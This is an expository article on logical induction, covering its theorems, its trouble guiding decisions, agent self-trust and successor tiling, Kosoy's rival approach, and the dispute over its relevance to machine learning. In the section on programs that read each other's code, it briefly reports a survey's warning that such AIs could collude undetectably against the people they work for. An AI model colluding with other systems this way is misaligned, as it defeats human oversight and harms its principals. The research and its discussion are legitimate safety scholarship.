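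Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences they cannot yet settle. Suppose a program can quickly write out groups of seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true. The total of the seven prices on day n then approaches 3, even if the prices don't yet show which three are true. A trader enforces this by buying one share of each sentence when the total is below 3 and selling one of each when it is above. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor is inductively coherent, so it can learn logical relations at least as well as MIRI's earlier algorithm.

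The theorem on frequencies is that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p if the claims φₙ form a pseudorandom sequence with frequency p. A sequence of claims that PA can settle is pseudorandom with frequency p if the claims picked out by any efficient rule are true with a frequency that approaches p. The rule may give claims partial weight and may use the market's own prices, as long as it varies continuously with them. The digits of pi are only assumed to qualify as pseudorandom. Yuan noted in 2016 that it was a wide open problem even whether each digit makes up a tenth of pi's expansion.

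A stronger version of the theorem covers ever-larger batches, a case where standard online learning fails. Like EvOp, it relies only on claims spaced far enough apart. If no efficient trader can predict the batches, the price approaches 0.50.

That is the right price, but it can look badly calibrated. During a batch of a billion true claims, the market keeps pricing each one at 50%. The calibration theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee. Among the claims that the market prices at about 80%, if the share that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. If the share keeps swinging, it only has to return close to 80% again and again, and it may be far off in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market's average error approaches zero on sequences where an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

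A logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices also become accurate. For example, the market assigns a probability to the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.60 and 0.70". That probability is close to 1 if the price is inside the range by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by at least a small margin. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero as n grows. The theorem gives no guarantee at the edges of the range, so sentences like χₙ do not contradict it. A related theorem concerns self-trust, a reasoner's confidence in its own later beliefs.

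### Why the criterion is the main result

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed logical induction to have only two of them: a program can compute its probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then prove that ten others follow, including coherence in the limit, learned frequencies and non-dogmatism.

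The proofs of these properties use only the criterion, not the details of the algorithm. Each shows that if a market lacked the property, some efficient trader would exploit it. Any faster logical inductor would therefore have the same properties without new proofs. The algorithm shows that a program can satisfy the criterion, but many of its details are arbitrary, including the order in which it lists traders and fractions, which affects its running time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the criterion to the classical Dutch book condition, a single requirement that likewise supports a whole theory of probability.

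Later accounts also introduce logical induction by its criterion. For example, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents it as a precise way for a program with limited computing power to have graded confidence, before it finds a proof, about what an unfamiliar program will do.

A logical inductor lacks three of the 17 properties. It does not become certain of every true general rule as it sees more instances, and no computable method with its other properties could. It is also inefficient, and it cannot direct its effort towards a question that someone needs answered. In the comments on Yuan's post, Corfield pointed to this last gap and asked whether the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture wasn't one of the most interesting parts of the subject. Replying to the discussion that followed, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, argued that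 if mathematicians have some mental procedure for making good guesses, a polynomial-time program can presumably carry it out. A trader could then use that program to bet, and the market's probabilities would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

That argument is correct about the limit, but it offers little guidance on how to make good guesses. The algorithm would acquire the mathematicians' skill only by trying every program, and a program with that skill would probably be far longer than 100 bits. Even for a 100-bit program, the bound on profitable trades is too large to be useful in practice.

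Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a logical induction market could price claims about the physical world, such as the bits of a webcam image, alongside claims about mathematics. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) objects that the framework does not readily extend beyond formal logic, because it learns from observations without using the structure of first-order sentences. The definitions only require events to be true or false, so the objection seems to be about how well such a market would learn rather than whether one could exist.

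No finite record of a system's probabilities can show whether the system meets the logical induction criterion. An Open Philanthropy adviser raised the same objection to inductive coherence. In finite time, someone can still choose a particular trader, run it against the system's probabilities and count its winnings.

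## Attempts to build self-trust and decision-making on logical induction since 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical inductors could replace the logically omniscient reasoners in game theory, economics and theoretical models of AI, and they called the framework a first step towards models of agents that reason about themselves. But an agent has to choose actions as well as assign good probabilities, and one that can change its own code must also decide whether to rely on its future self. The 2016 paper proves a theorem about a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, but none about choosing actions.

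### What a logical inductor concludes about its later self

A Bayesian who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of a claim already believes it today. Logical inductors have a similar property, although their beliefs also change through calculation. Let f(n) be a day later than n. For any sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write out quickly, the probability that the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n approaches, as n grows, the probability that it expects on day n to assign to φₙ on day f(n).

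Traders enforce this. Suppose a share of φₙ costs 40 cents today, but the market's expected price for it on a later day is 70 cents. A trader can buy a share for 40 cents and sell for 70 cents a promise to pay the share's price on that later day. Selling the share then raises exactly enough to keep the promise, so the trader makes 30 cents.

The self-trust theorem is about the cases in which the later price turns out to be high. Fix a threshold p, such as 0.95. Let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most p, and 1 if it exceeds p by more than a small margin, with a steady rise in between. Write Eₙ for an expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) for a quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

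Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ p · Eₙ(Iₙ),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose the market prices φₙ at 0.30 today and Eₙ(Iₙ) is 0.20, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the later price will exceed 0.95. By the theorem, the left side is at least about 0.19, and dividing by 0.20 gives 0.95. So a reasoner that now doubts φₙ still holds that if it later becomes 95% confident in φₙ, then φₙ is at least 95% likely. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving the corresponding general statement about its own proofs.

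The gradual rise in Iₙ matters for sentences about the later price itself. Let φₙ be equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.50". If the later price is exactly 0.50, φₙ is false, so a reasoner should not defer to that price. Logical inductors correctly give φₙ a probability near 0 on the assumption that the later price is exactly 0.50, and about 0.50 on the assumption that it is extremely close to 0.50.

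The theorem covers much less than the successor problem that had motivated MIRI. It holds in the limit, so on any particular day a logical inductor may distrust its later self for no good reason. The later self is also the same pricing program with more time and more proved theorems, so the theorem doesn't help an AI that builds a successor with a different design. It doesn't help with successors that have different goals either, since a logical inductor has no goals. Finally, the later price is defined mathematically as the output of a known program, but a physical machine that is supposed to run this program could have faulty memory, or someone could have tampered with it.

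A related theorem does bear on a different reasoner. If a theory stronger than PA, such as the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, then for any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA becomes confident that the theory yields no contradiction in a proof of up to f(n) symbols. Consistency gives partial reassurance about a successor that reasons in the stronger theory. A consistent theory that includes PA can't prove that a program never crashes if the program does crash, because PA would prove the crash. But it can still prove that a program eventually halts when the program actually runs forever.

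### Why prices do not tell an agent what to do

The obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to use the inductor to estimate the expected payoff given each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an agent uses this method every day to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and keeps the one it takes. It should learn to take the $10 note.

An agent that uses share prices to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note can choose wrongly if, for example, a share of "the agent takes the $10" is priced at 0.001 and a share of "the agent takes the $10 and gains $10 by it" at 0.0001. Dividing the second price by the first, the agent estimates only a 10% chance of gaining $10 if it takes the $10 note. If it would otherwise gain nothing from that note, the expected payoff is $1, so it takes the $5. The deductive process then reveals that the agent took the $5,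 and both shares become worthless. Both prices were within 0.001 of the truth, but their ratio was badly wrong, and nothing that happened that day exposed the error.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out this difficulty in 2017. Garrabrant described a logical inductor that leads the agent to take the $5 forever. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that the $10 note will be worth nothing, with the bet cancelled unless the agent takes that note. The bet keeps the agent from taking the $10, so it is always cancelled and the trader never loses money. Other traders correctly predict the note's value but have too little wealth to move the price.

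If the inductor gave probability 1 to everything already proved and obeyed the rules of logic exactly, simple arithmetic would determine what each note is worth, which would fix this particular example. The fix fails when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to learn it from experience, which is the situation logical induction was supposed to handle.

Garrabrant and colleagues had listed a more general version of the problem among their open questions. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, the mathematician could have described the strange elliptic curves that would have to exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, logic alone allows any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. The same difficulty arises in asking what would happen if a deterministic agent took an action that it will not take.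 A logical inductor may have sensible beliefs about such cases before the deductive process rules them out, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that it would.

A common response is to make the agent explore by occasionally choosing an action at random. If our agent takes a random note on 2% of days, it will pick the $10 this way about ten times in a thousand days. Each trial settles bets about the $10, the wealthy trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 on nearly all the remaining days. But an agent that makes many decisions can't safely try every action, because some are disastrous even if taken once.

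Exploration can also lead the agent to a worse policy. Suppose the agent keeps the note it takes and also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. If it takes the $5 on 99% of days, the bonus is about $99, for a total of about $104. If it takes the $10 on 99% of days, the bonus is about $1, for a total of about $11. The market cannot predict which days are for exploring, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever note the agent takes. The agent therefore always finds that taking the $10 earns it $5 more, so it settles on the $10 and gets about $11 a day instead of $104.

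*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends the use of conditional expectations to evaluate actions. It argues that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against any agent whose conditional expectations differ from its expectations about what an action would bring about. If that is right, the agent divided the right prices to calculate its expectation, but there was no reason for the result to be accurate when it never takes the action.

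### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by making no claims about what untaken actions would have paid. In their setting, an agent faces a series of decisions, each with finitely many options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it picks. It also announces an estimate of its reward each time. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

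- It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most zero in the limit.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total reward in those tests must fall further and further behind the total promised, without limit.

In the banknote example, suppose the $5 note gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 note a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5 would have to justify rejecting the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1", but every test of that hypothesis yields exactly the expected reward. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, after which its estimate must be 1. Since the agent may not overestimate on average, its average reward must also approach 1, so it takes the $10 almost every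 time.

The main theorem is that such agents exist and that a program can run them. The construction holds an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. To keep giving each hypothesis new chances, the construction grants it a small allowance every round, such as 1/(ni²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. These allowances add up to infinity for each hypothesis, but the total paid per round shrinks to zero. Over the first million rounds they total about 24, which limits the agent's average overestimate to 0.000024.

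The agent needs only slightly more computing time than each of its hypotheses. If each takes time of order g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time of order g(t)q(t), where q grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, time of order g(t) is not enough.

The criterion implies several desirable properties. If one option always guarantees at least a certain reward, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, the agent comes to earn at least that much on average. If an option's reward depends on digits of pi that the agent cannot predict, the agent learns to value the option at its average reward. For example, if it can choose between a reward equal to a remote binary digit of pi and a certain reward of 0.6, it learns to take the 0.6.

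The agent can also handle a problem that a logically omniscient one cannot. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program picks A, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would pick A would pick B, because B would be worth 1, and if it knew it would pick B it would pick A, so no such agent can exist. The inductive agent finds that picking B always pays nothing, and settles on A. This example also explains why Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard. After a thousand rounds of A, the agent's regret is 500 because B seems to have been worth 1 every time, but the agent could never have collected that money.

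They also prove that when two of these agents play a game repeatedly, each in the limit gets at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Conversely, for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of these agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include near-constant cooperation, even though each agent cares only about the current round. But they also include patterns barely better than constant defection, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely.

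The criterion has serious limitations for anyone who wants a safe agent. It is short-sighted by design, since it requires the best reward in the present decision regardless of the effect on later ones. It also holds only in the limit, and the wait can be extremely long. With the allowances above, suppose the first hypothesis recommends the $5 note and only the tenth recommends the $10. The tenth must save more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

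Testing hypotheses is a further problem. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends pressing a button and predicts a reward of 1, but the reward is always 0. Each press counts only 1 against the hypothesis, so an agent that keeps rejecting it must press the button infinitely often, though the presses may become very rare. This is harmless if the agent's choices don't affect later decision problems, but unacceptable if the button does permanent damage.

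Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent coherent beliefs, and whether the theory could help anyone build better real systems. They conjecture that one could use a logical inductor combined with random exploration to build one of their agents, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require randomness.

### Trust between an agent and its successors

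Since 2024, Demski has studied when an agent will let its successors keep its properties, a question the self-trust theorem does not address. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this project, also frames the question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another. In the discussion below it, Demski reports having lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results for probabilistic agents seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious.

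Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An ordinary agent keeps its money when it sees heads. But before the toss, committing to pay was worth $45 on average, so the same agent would have rewritten itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

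Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy, meaning an action for every possible observation, in one calculation. The theorem assumes fairness, which means that a policy's expected value depends only on its outward behaviour, after any self-modifications have had their effect. The agent then never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. The proof replaces the self-modifying policy with one that acts the same way from the start and only appears to modify itself. Fairness implies that the two policies have the same expected value.

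This result involves hardly any self-trust, because one calculation determines every action and no part of the agent has to rely on another. In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent chooses each action separately while uncertain about the others, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button, twice. It knows which press it is making, but its memory of the first is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that its other press is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green $1, so it presses red. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

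For this version, the theorem also needs to assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions, taken by itself, looks at least as good to the agent as the action it would otherwise take. This rules out cases like the one with the buttons. The agent then never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent rightly approves of its own decisions. They also try weaker assumptions, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches. Both theorems still allow an agent to modify itself when it is indifferent to doing so.

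None of these theorems uses logical induction. Their agents have an ordinary probability distribution over outcomes, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note that tries to replace that distribution with a logical inductor, lists a coherent prior and logical omniscience among the theorems' assumptions. An earlier theorem did use logical inductors. It showed that, over a fixed number of steps, an agent with two possible actions comes to trust its own later choices at least as much as any other sequence of actions that a program can quickly write out. But it assumed that the agent knows what each sequence would lead to, which is the banknote problem again.

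Logical induction and updateless decision theory are hard to combine because an updateless agent needs a prior to go back to. If the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent has to act on the probabilities it would have had before calculating the digit. A logical inductor has a series of daily prices but no fixed prior, and nobody knows which day's prices it should use. Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* treats this as a real drawback of the updateless approach and raises the question of which mathematical truths the prior should contain. The drawback seems especially serious for trust between humans and AIs, who may not describe the world with the same concepts.

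Demski has since returned to logical induction to study a case without updatelessness. MATS's page *Abram Demski* describes the project, which is open to trainees in AI safety research. One logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, another represents an AI's progress, and the project aims to determine when one should trust the other. Demski expects the work, if it goes well, to give useful advice to engineers, including those who build language models. A theorem about when to trust another inductor would fill the largest gap in the 2016 result, but so far the project has only a question and a model.

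### Kosoy's case for leaving logic out

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of safe AI, thinks that researchers should not build logic into these theories. In a 2019 exchange with Demski, Kosoy argued for starting from what an agent should achieve rather than from speculation about how it thinks. Researchers usually state that goal as a regret bound, a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with one that already knew its environment. Kosoy saw how good predictions help an agent earn reward but was not convinced that logic does. Kosoy expected that anything tractable that came out of the logical approach would be redundant given a simpler approach without logic.

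Kosoy's alternative for reasoning about computations is an agent that learns from rewards and has access to a computer. It can run any program for a limited time, and it learns which programs are worth running. Suppose a short but slow program describes some part of the world. Because the program is short, the agent can identify it from a few observations, but it runs too slowly for the agent to use in time to act. A much longer program gives the same outputs quickly, but learning it from the world alone would take a huge number of observations. In its free time, however, the agent can run both programs and learn, without proving anything, that they agree. From then on it can use the fast one.

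Demski replied that the two of them wanted different things from a theory. Kosoy had a fairly settled idea of regret and wanted whatever helps to keep it low, while Demski was trying to understand things that people evidently do, such as judging how likely an unproved statement is. Attempts to model this tend to produce something infeasible, like logical induction, but Demski thought such a model still shows what doing the task well would mean, even if people must do it some other way. Demski also argued that someone can learn the rules of chess quickly and then improve a great deal by thinking, so a theory that covers only learning from experience misses something. An agent could practise on computations it can finish, and so learn to judge those it can't.

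Kosoy agreed that this last idea had merit but thought the agent with a computer already captured it. Kosoy also credited logical induction with encouraging a move from hypotheses that describe the whole world to partial ones, which cover only some regularities. For example, a trader that uses only the fact that two prices should add up to 1 is a partial hypothesis. The two therefore agreed about much of what they had learned from logical induction but disagreed about whether the logic in it mattered. Demski conceded that it was important to ask whether logical induction helps anyone do something new in learning from rewards, but answered only from personal experience, having learned from it how to think about partial models.

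Kosoy's approach has since produced a kind of guarantee that logical induction lacks. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner that repeatedly picks an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward. Each hypothesis only limits the possible outcomes. For example, it might fix the average total of two readings but let an adversary choose how the total divides between them. The learner does not know which hypothesis is true, and its regret is measured against the best reward it could guarantee against any adversary if it did know.

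Kosoy and Pathak give a learner for hypotheses that consist of linear equations about average outcomes. Under some geometric conditions, it runs in polynomial time and its regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. Ignoring constand logarithmic factors, the average regret per round is 0.001 over a million rounds and 0.0001 over a hundred million. No learner can improve on √T by more than constant or logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so efficient methods for them are unlikely.

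Someone using this learner can calculate in advance how long it needs, which the user of a logical inductor can't do. But its subject is much narrower. It handles linear rules and does not reason about unproved claims, so it doesn't replace logical induction for mathematics. Kosoy and Pathak connect it to alignment through a different problem, which is that an AI has to learn about people and other AIs too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe completely. They call the result a small step.

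### Programs that read each other's code

Logical induction might be useful in games between programs, because each program's move is a logical fact that the other may not have time to work out. In the 2026 survey, Levine starts with programs that cooperate if they find a proof, within their budget, that the other will cooperate. Levine suggests that until such a program finds a proof, it could use the price of "the opponent cooperates" in a logical induction market as its confidence that the opponent will cooperate.

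Levine does not say how the program should act on that price, and the price alone does not settle the choice. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the price is 0.80 and the program treats the opponent's move as fixed, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 4.2, so it defects, as it would at any price. Cooperation can look better only if the opponent's move depends on the program's own. If the chance that the opponent cooperates is 90% when the program cooperates and 10% when it defects, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

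Those two figures are conditional probabilities, and one of them is always about a move the program does not make. A program that has always defected has no evidence for the 90% figure. Random exploration may not supply that evidence, because an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the program cannot foresee its random moves. The exploration then shows no connection between the two players' choices, and the program learns to defect.

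Levine mentions another approach, in which each program runs the other's code and responds to the result. Each program also has a small chance of acting without running the other's code, which stops the two from simulating each other forever. Its supporters consider this approach more robust than searching for proofs. The survey also warns that programs able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect.

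Levine's open problem for mathematicians in this area is about the length of proofs. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of cooperation exists but not that it is short. Levine asks how much longer the proof of the theorem's conclusion can be than the proof of its premise, and how large a budget two copies of a proof-searching program need before they cooperate. With an answer that gave explicit constants, a designer would know how much computing time to allow. Nobody has posed a comparably definite problem about how a program should act on a logical inductor's prices.

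## The dispute over transfer to machine learning since 2017

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which would cover about half of MIRI's budget each year. Its 2016 grant had been $500,000. The main reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and widely regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

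Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research on balance. It had become more confident only that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other AI safety research. The review had helped it judge the technical quality of the work, which had been difficult in 2016. Earlier that year, Daniel Dewey had been mostly pessimistic about the separate question of whether good mathematics would help make neural networks safe.

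### Dewey's odds

Dewey assessed what MIRI called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of its research that aims to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Logical uncertainty is one of its topics. Dewey gave four rough probabilities, the first and third with question marks:

- 25% that HRAD would be applicable to advanced AI systems.
- 20% that HRAD, if it matured and people did relatively little other alignment research, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI at all.
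- 75% that other research, especially on training AI to reason as people do, was more promising.
- 10% that mature HRAD work would be very helpful once this other research is taken into account. Dewey considered this the figure that should guide decisions.

The 20% and the 10% are both conditional on the theory reaching maturity, so the chance that HRAD both succeeds and helps must be lower. If HRAD's usefulness were independent of how well other research went, a 75% chance that the alternative works would reduce the 20% to 5%. Dewey's higher figure of 10% makes sense if HRAD is most likely to matter when the alternative fails.

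Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own. He also wanted someone to fund HRAD because few others would, but thought MIRI was already about the right size.

Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of the time. At the end of 2026 the most capable systems are still large neural networks, so by Dewey's reasoning the figure should now be lower.

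### Whether any such theory has helped before

Dewey looked for cases in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided the problem. He found none. The closest precedents were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses a form of Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Neither precedent seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was hoping for much more.

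Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalizing complex hypotheses and searching a tree of possible moves. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better precedents than AIXI, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help machine learning much as Bayesian justifications already do.

Rohin Shah, a machine learning and AI safety researcher, had a similar exchange with supporters of MIRI. Shah was fairly confident that logical induction and updateless decision theory have little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. He expected the same to be true of the first powerful AI systems, but with less confidence. Another researcher accepted the claim about the two game-playing systems but pointed out that probability theory and game theory heavily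 influence how people build them. Shah agreed that he would be wrong about powerful AI if the newer theories became that influential. If powerful AI arrived soon, he would be surprised to see them gain that influence in time.

Probability theory is a good precedent. It is a complete set of axioms for one aspect of reasoning, which is what Dewey was looking for, and it guides the design of systems that never compute exact Bayesian probabilities. But it does so by supplying quantities that engineers can measure. Developers commonly train a language model to reduce a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If a certain word comes next 70% of the time, a model that gives it 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76. The true probabilities always have the lowest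 expected loss, so developers can improve a model by reducing the loss step by step.

The logical induction criterion provides no such score, because no finite number of predictions can violate it. A developer could instead count the winnings of a few traders, but the score would depend on which traders the developer thought of.

### What survives approximation

Practical systems would have to use approximations of HRAD results. Dewey thought it plausible that these approximations would lose most of the properties that made the theory attractive, though he had gathered no evidence about this.

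The proofs about logical induction allow a partial check of whether its properties would transfer, because each property depends on traders that would exploit a market without it. A practical version would have to drop nearly all the traders, since there are about a billion 30-bit programs alone. If it kept a thousand, it would be protected only against errors that those traders could profit from. If none of them bet on some family of theorems, the market might price those theorems at 0.40 forever. Protection against a thousand known errors could still be useful, but the criterion was attractive because it also covered errors nobody had thought of.

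Practical Bayesian methods also lose theoretical guarantees. Engineers still use them because they can measure how well an approximation predicts. They could test an approximate logical inductor the same way, on claims they can later settle. The case for using it would then rest on its test results, as with any other machine learning method, rather than on the theorems.

### A specification for reasoners of any kind

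Alex Zhu, who was not speaking for MIRI, thought agent foundations should supply formal specifications of good reasoning. In Zhu's view, critics had misunderstood this purpose and imagined an AI with a logical induction module and a decision theory module, a plan Zhu considered doomed. Zhu thought the logical induction algorithm matters mainly because it proves that the logical induction criterion can be met. Zhu would expect a safe AI's reasoning to meet that criterion even if the AI consisted entirely of neural networks that nobody can interpret.

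Zhu described the criterion as the exact condition for a reasoner never to get permanently stuck in a persistent error, or "epistemic pit". For example, suppose an AI writes programs and always assigns a 99% probability to its latest program passing a test run, though 30% of them fail. A trader could sell a share in each prediction for 99 cents and pay out $1 on the 70% of shares whose programs pass, gaining an average of 29 cents a share for as long as the AI keeps making the mistake.

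Treating the logical induction criterion as a specification is a good answer to complaints about the algorithm's speed, because a specification does not have to be fast. But the criterion is hard to apply to a trained network. It applies to an endless sequence of prices for every sentence, whereas a trained network has fixed weights and accepts inputs of limited length, so somebody would first have to specify how the system continues to learn. Even then, no program could decide for every possible design whether it meets the criterion, though a mathematician might prove that a particular one does. The criterion also requires only that systematic errors be corrected eventually, so an AI that meets it may still make such an error throughout its working life.

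Alex Flint, an independent researcher, began studying logical induction out of curiosity and came to think that uncertainty about mathematics was a side issue. Flint reads the theory as explaining what it means for a physically possible machine to have degrees of belief at all. Reasoners get the benefits described by probability theory if they obey laws that no machine can obey in general, whereas the benefits of logical induction are weaker but within a machine's reach. Flint valued the theory mostly as an example of a theory of intelligent systems, since researchers have few of them.

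Flint's claim is more modest than Zhu's and easier to accept. Flint treats logical induction as a source of concepts, which can be judged by whether they change what people design. The clearest example so far is Kosoy's work on partial hypotheses, which has led to further theorems but not yet to a safer AI system.

### Whether the concepts fit neural networks

Dewey wrote that a neural network that learns to predict its inputs may, in theory, be described as approximating Solomonoff induction. The description might still be useless for understanding how the network works or how it might fail.

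Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that intelligence has a simple theory and called the opposite view "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum as mass times velocity and can build further laws on it. An organism's fitness is also real, but it depends on a great many details of its body and surroundings. If intelligence is more like fitness, researchers could find elegant theorems about ideal reasoners that reveal little about any actual one.

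Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, make the disagreement more exact. They call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of explanation on it, as economists hoped to do by deriving markets from individual preferences and then inflation from markets. An imprecise theory supports one further level at most. Shah expected MIRI's theories always to be imprecise. A theory of ideal belief would have to support an account of what training produces, and that account would have to support predictions about a particular network. An imprecise theory could not support those predictions because they are two levels away.

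Rice and Manheim also separate two goals that critics had treated as one. The first is to understand reasoning well enough to build at least one AI whose workings people understand. The second is to predict how any AI will behave, including one that nobody understands. They read Dewey as criticising the second goal. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it, though John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, had. The first goal doesn't require the theory to fit neural networks, but somebody would have to build a competitive AI in a different way before other developers build a dangerous one with neural networks.

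A researcher who believes that agent foundations is essential raises a more specific objection, that developers can treat their doubt about a network's behaviour as ordinary uncertainty about facts and reduce it with experiments. Strictly speaking, this doubt is logical uncertainty, because developers have all of the network's weights. But their position resembles that of a neuroscientist who records every neuron in a patient's brain to predict the patient's next word. She has no time to process all the readings, so she works from a summary, and her position is hardly different from that of someone with coarser sensors. Similarly, developers can run a network on any input they choose, but they don't know which inputs it will meet.

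The same researcher thinks this undermines MIRI's argument about successors. MIRI had imagined an AI that improves its own readable source code and has to trust computations it cannot predict. An AI made of trillions of unreadable parameters would probably train a new network instead. It would then face the alignment problem that people face now, and a method that worked for people might work for it too.

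This objection is convincing for a network's typical behaviour but less so for rare failures. If one input in ten million makes a network do something disastrous, a developer who tests 100,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The weights still determine the failure, so a developer who looks for it there is working out the consequences of known facts. Methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights may therefore be a counterexample to the view that theories of logical uncertainty cannot apply to neural networks.

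### Sceptical experts and slow science

Dewey also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers had become strong advocates for it. He considered whether MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual writing style had put them off. But most of the 2016 reviewers had described the papers accurately, and other topics MIRI had raised, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction, had attracted academic researchers.

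Dewey's own view of MIRI's work on decision theory weakens this argument. He was fairly sure that the work was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He based this mostly on the judgment of a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously, and noted that HRAD had no comparable support among AI researchers. Although it came from one expert and concerned one result, the review of logical induction that influenced the 2017 grant later provided some support of this kind.

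Supporters add that basic science often becomes useful only much later. Dewey granted this and cited Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing as precedents. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, goes further and argues that researchers in this field don't need experiments. Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by thinking, and physicists developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair argues that powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, while existing models don't show the behaviour in question. On this view, researchers already have enough information about agents but don't yet understand it.

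A critic replied beneath the essay that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful, but most mathematics never becomes useful, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic added that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and that if a theory of agency offers no insight into either, there is little reason to expect it to fit the first dangerous AI. Another reader answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought alone has produced some of the most valuable concepts in science, such as Galileo's principle of relativity. The critic responded that scientists had to test such ideas against observations before they could rely on them.

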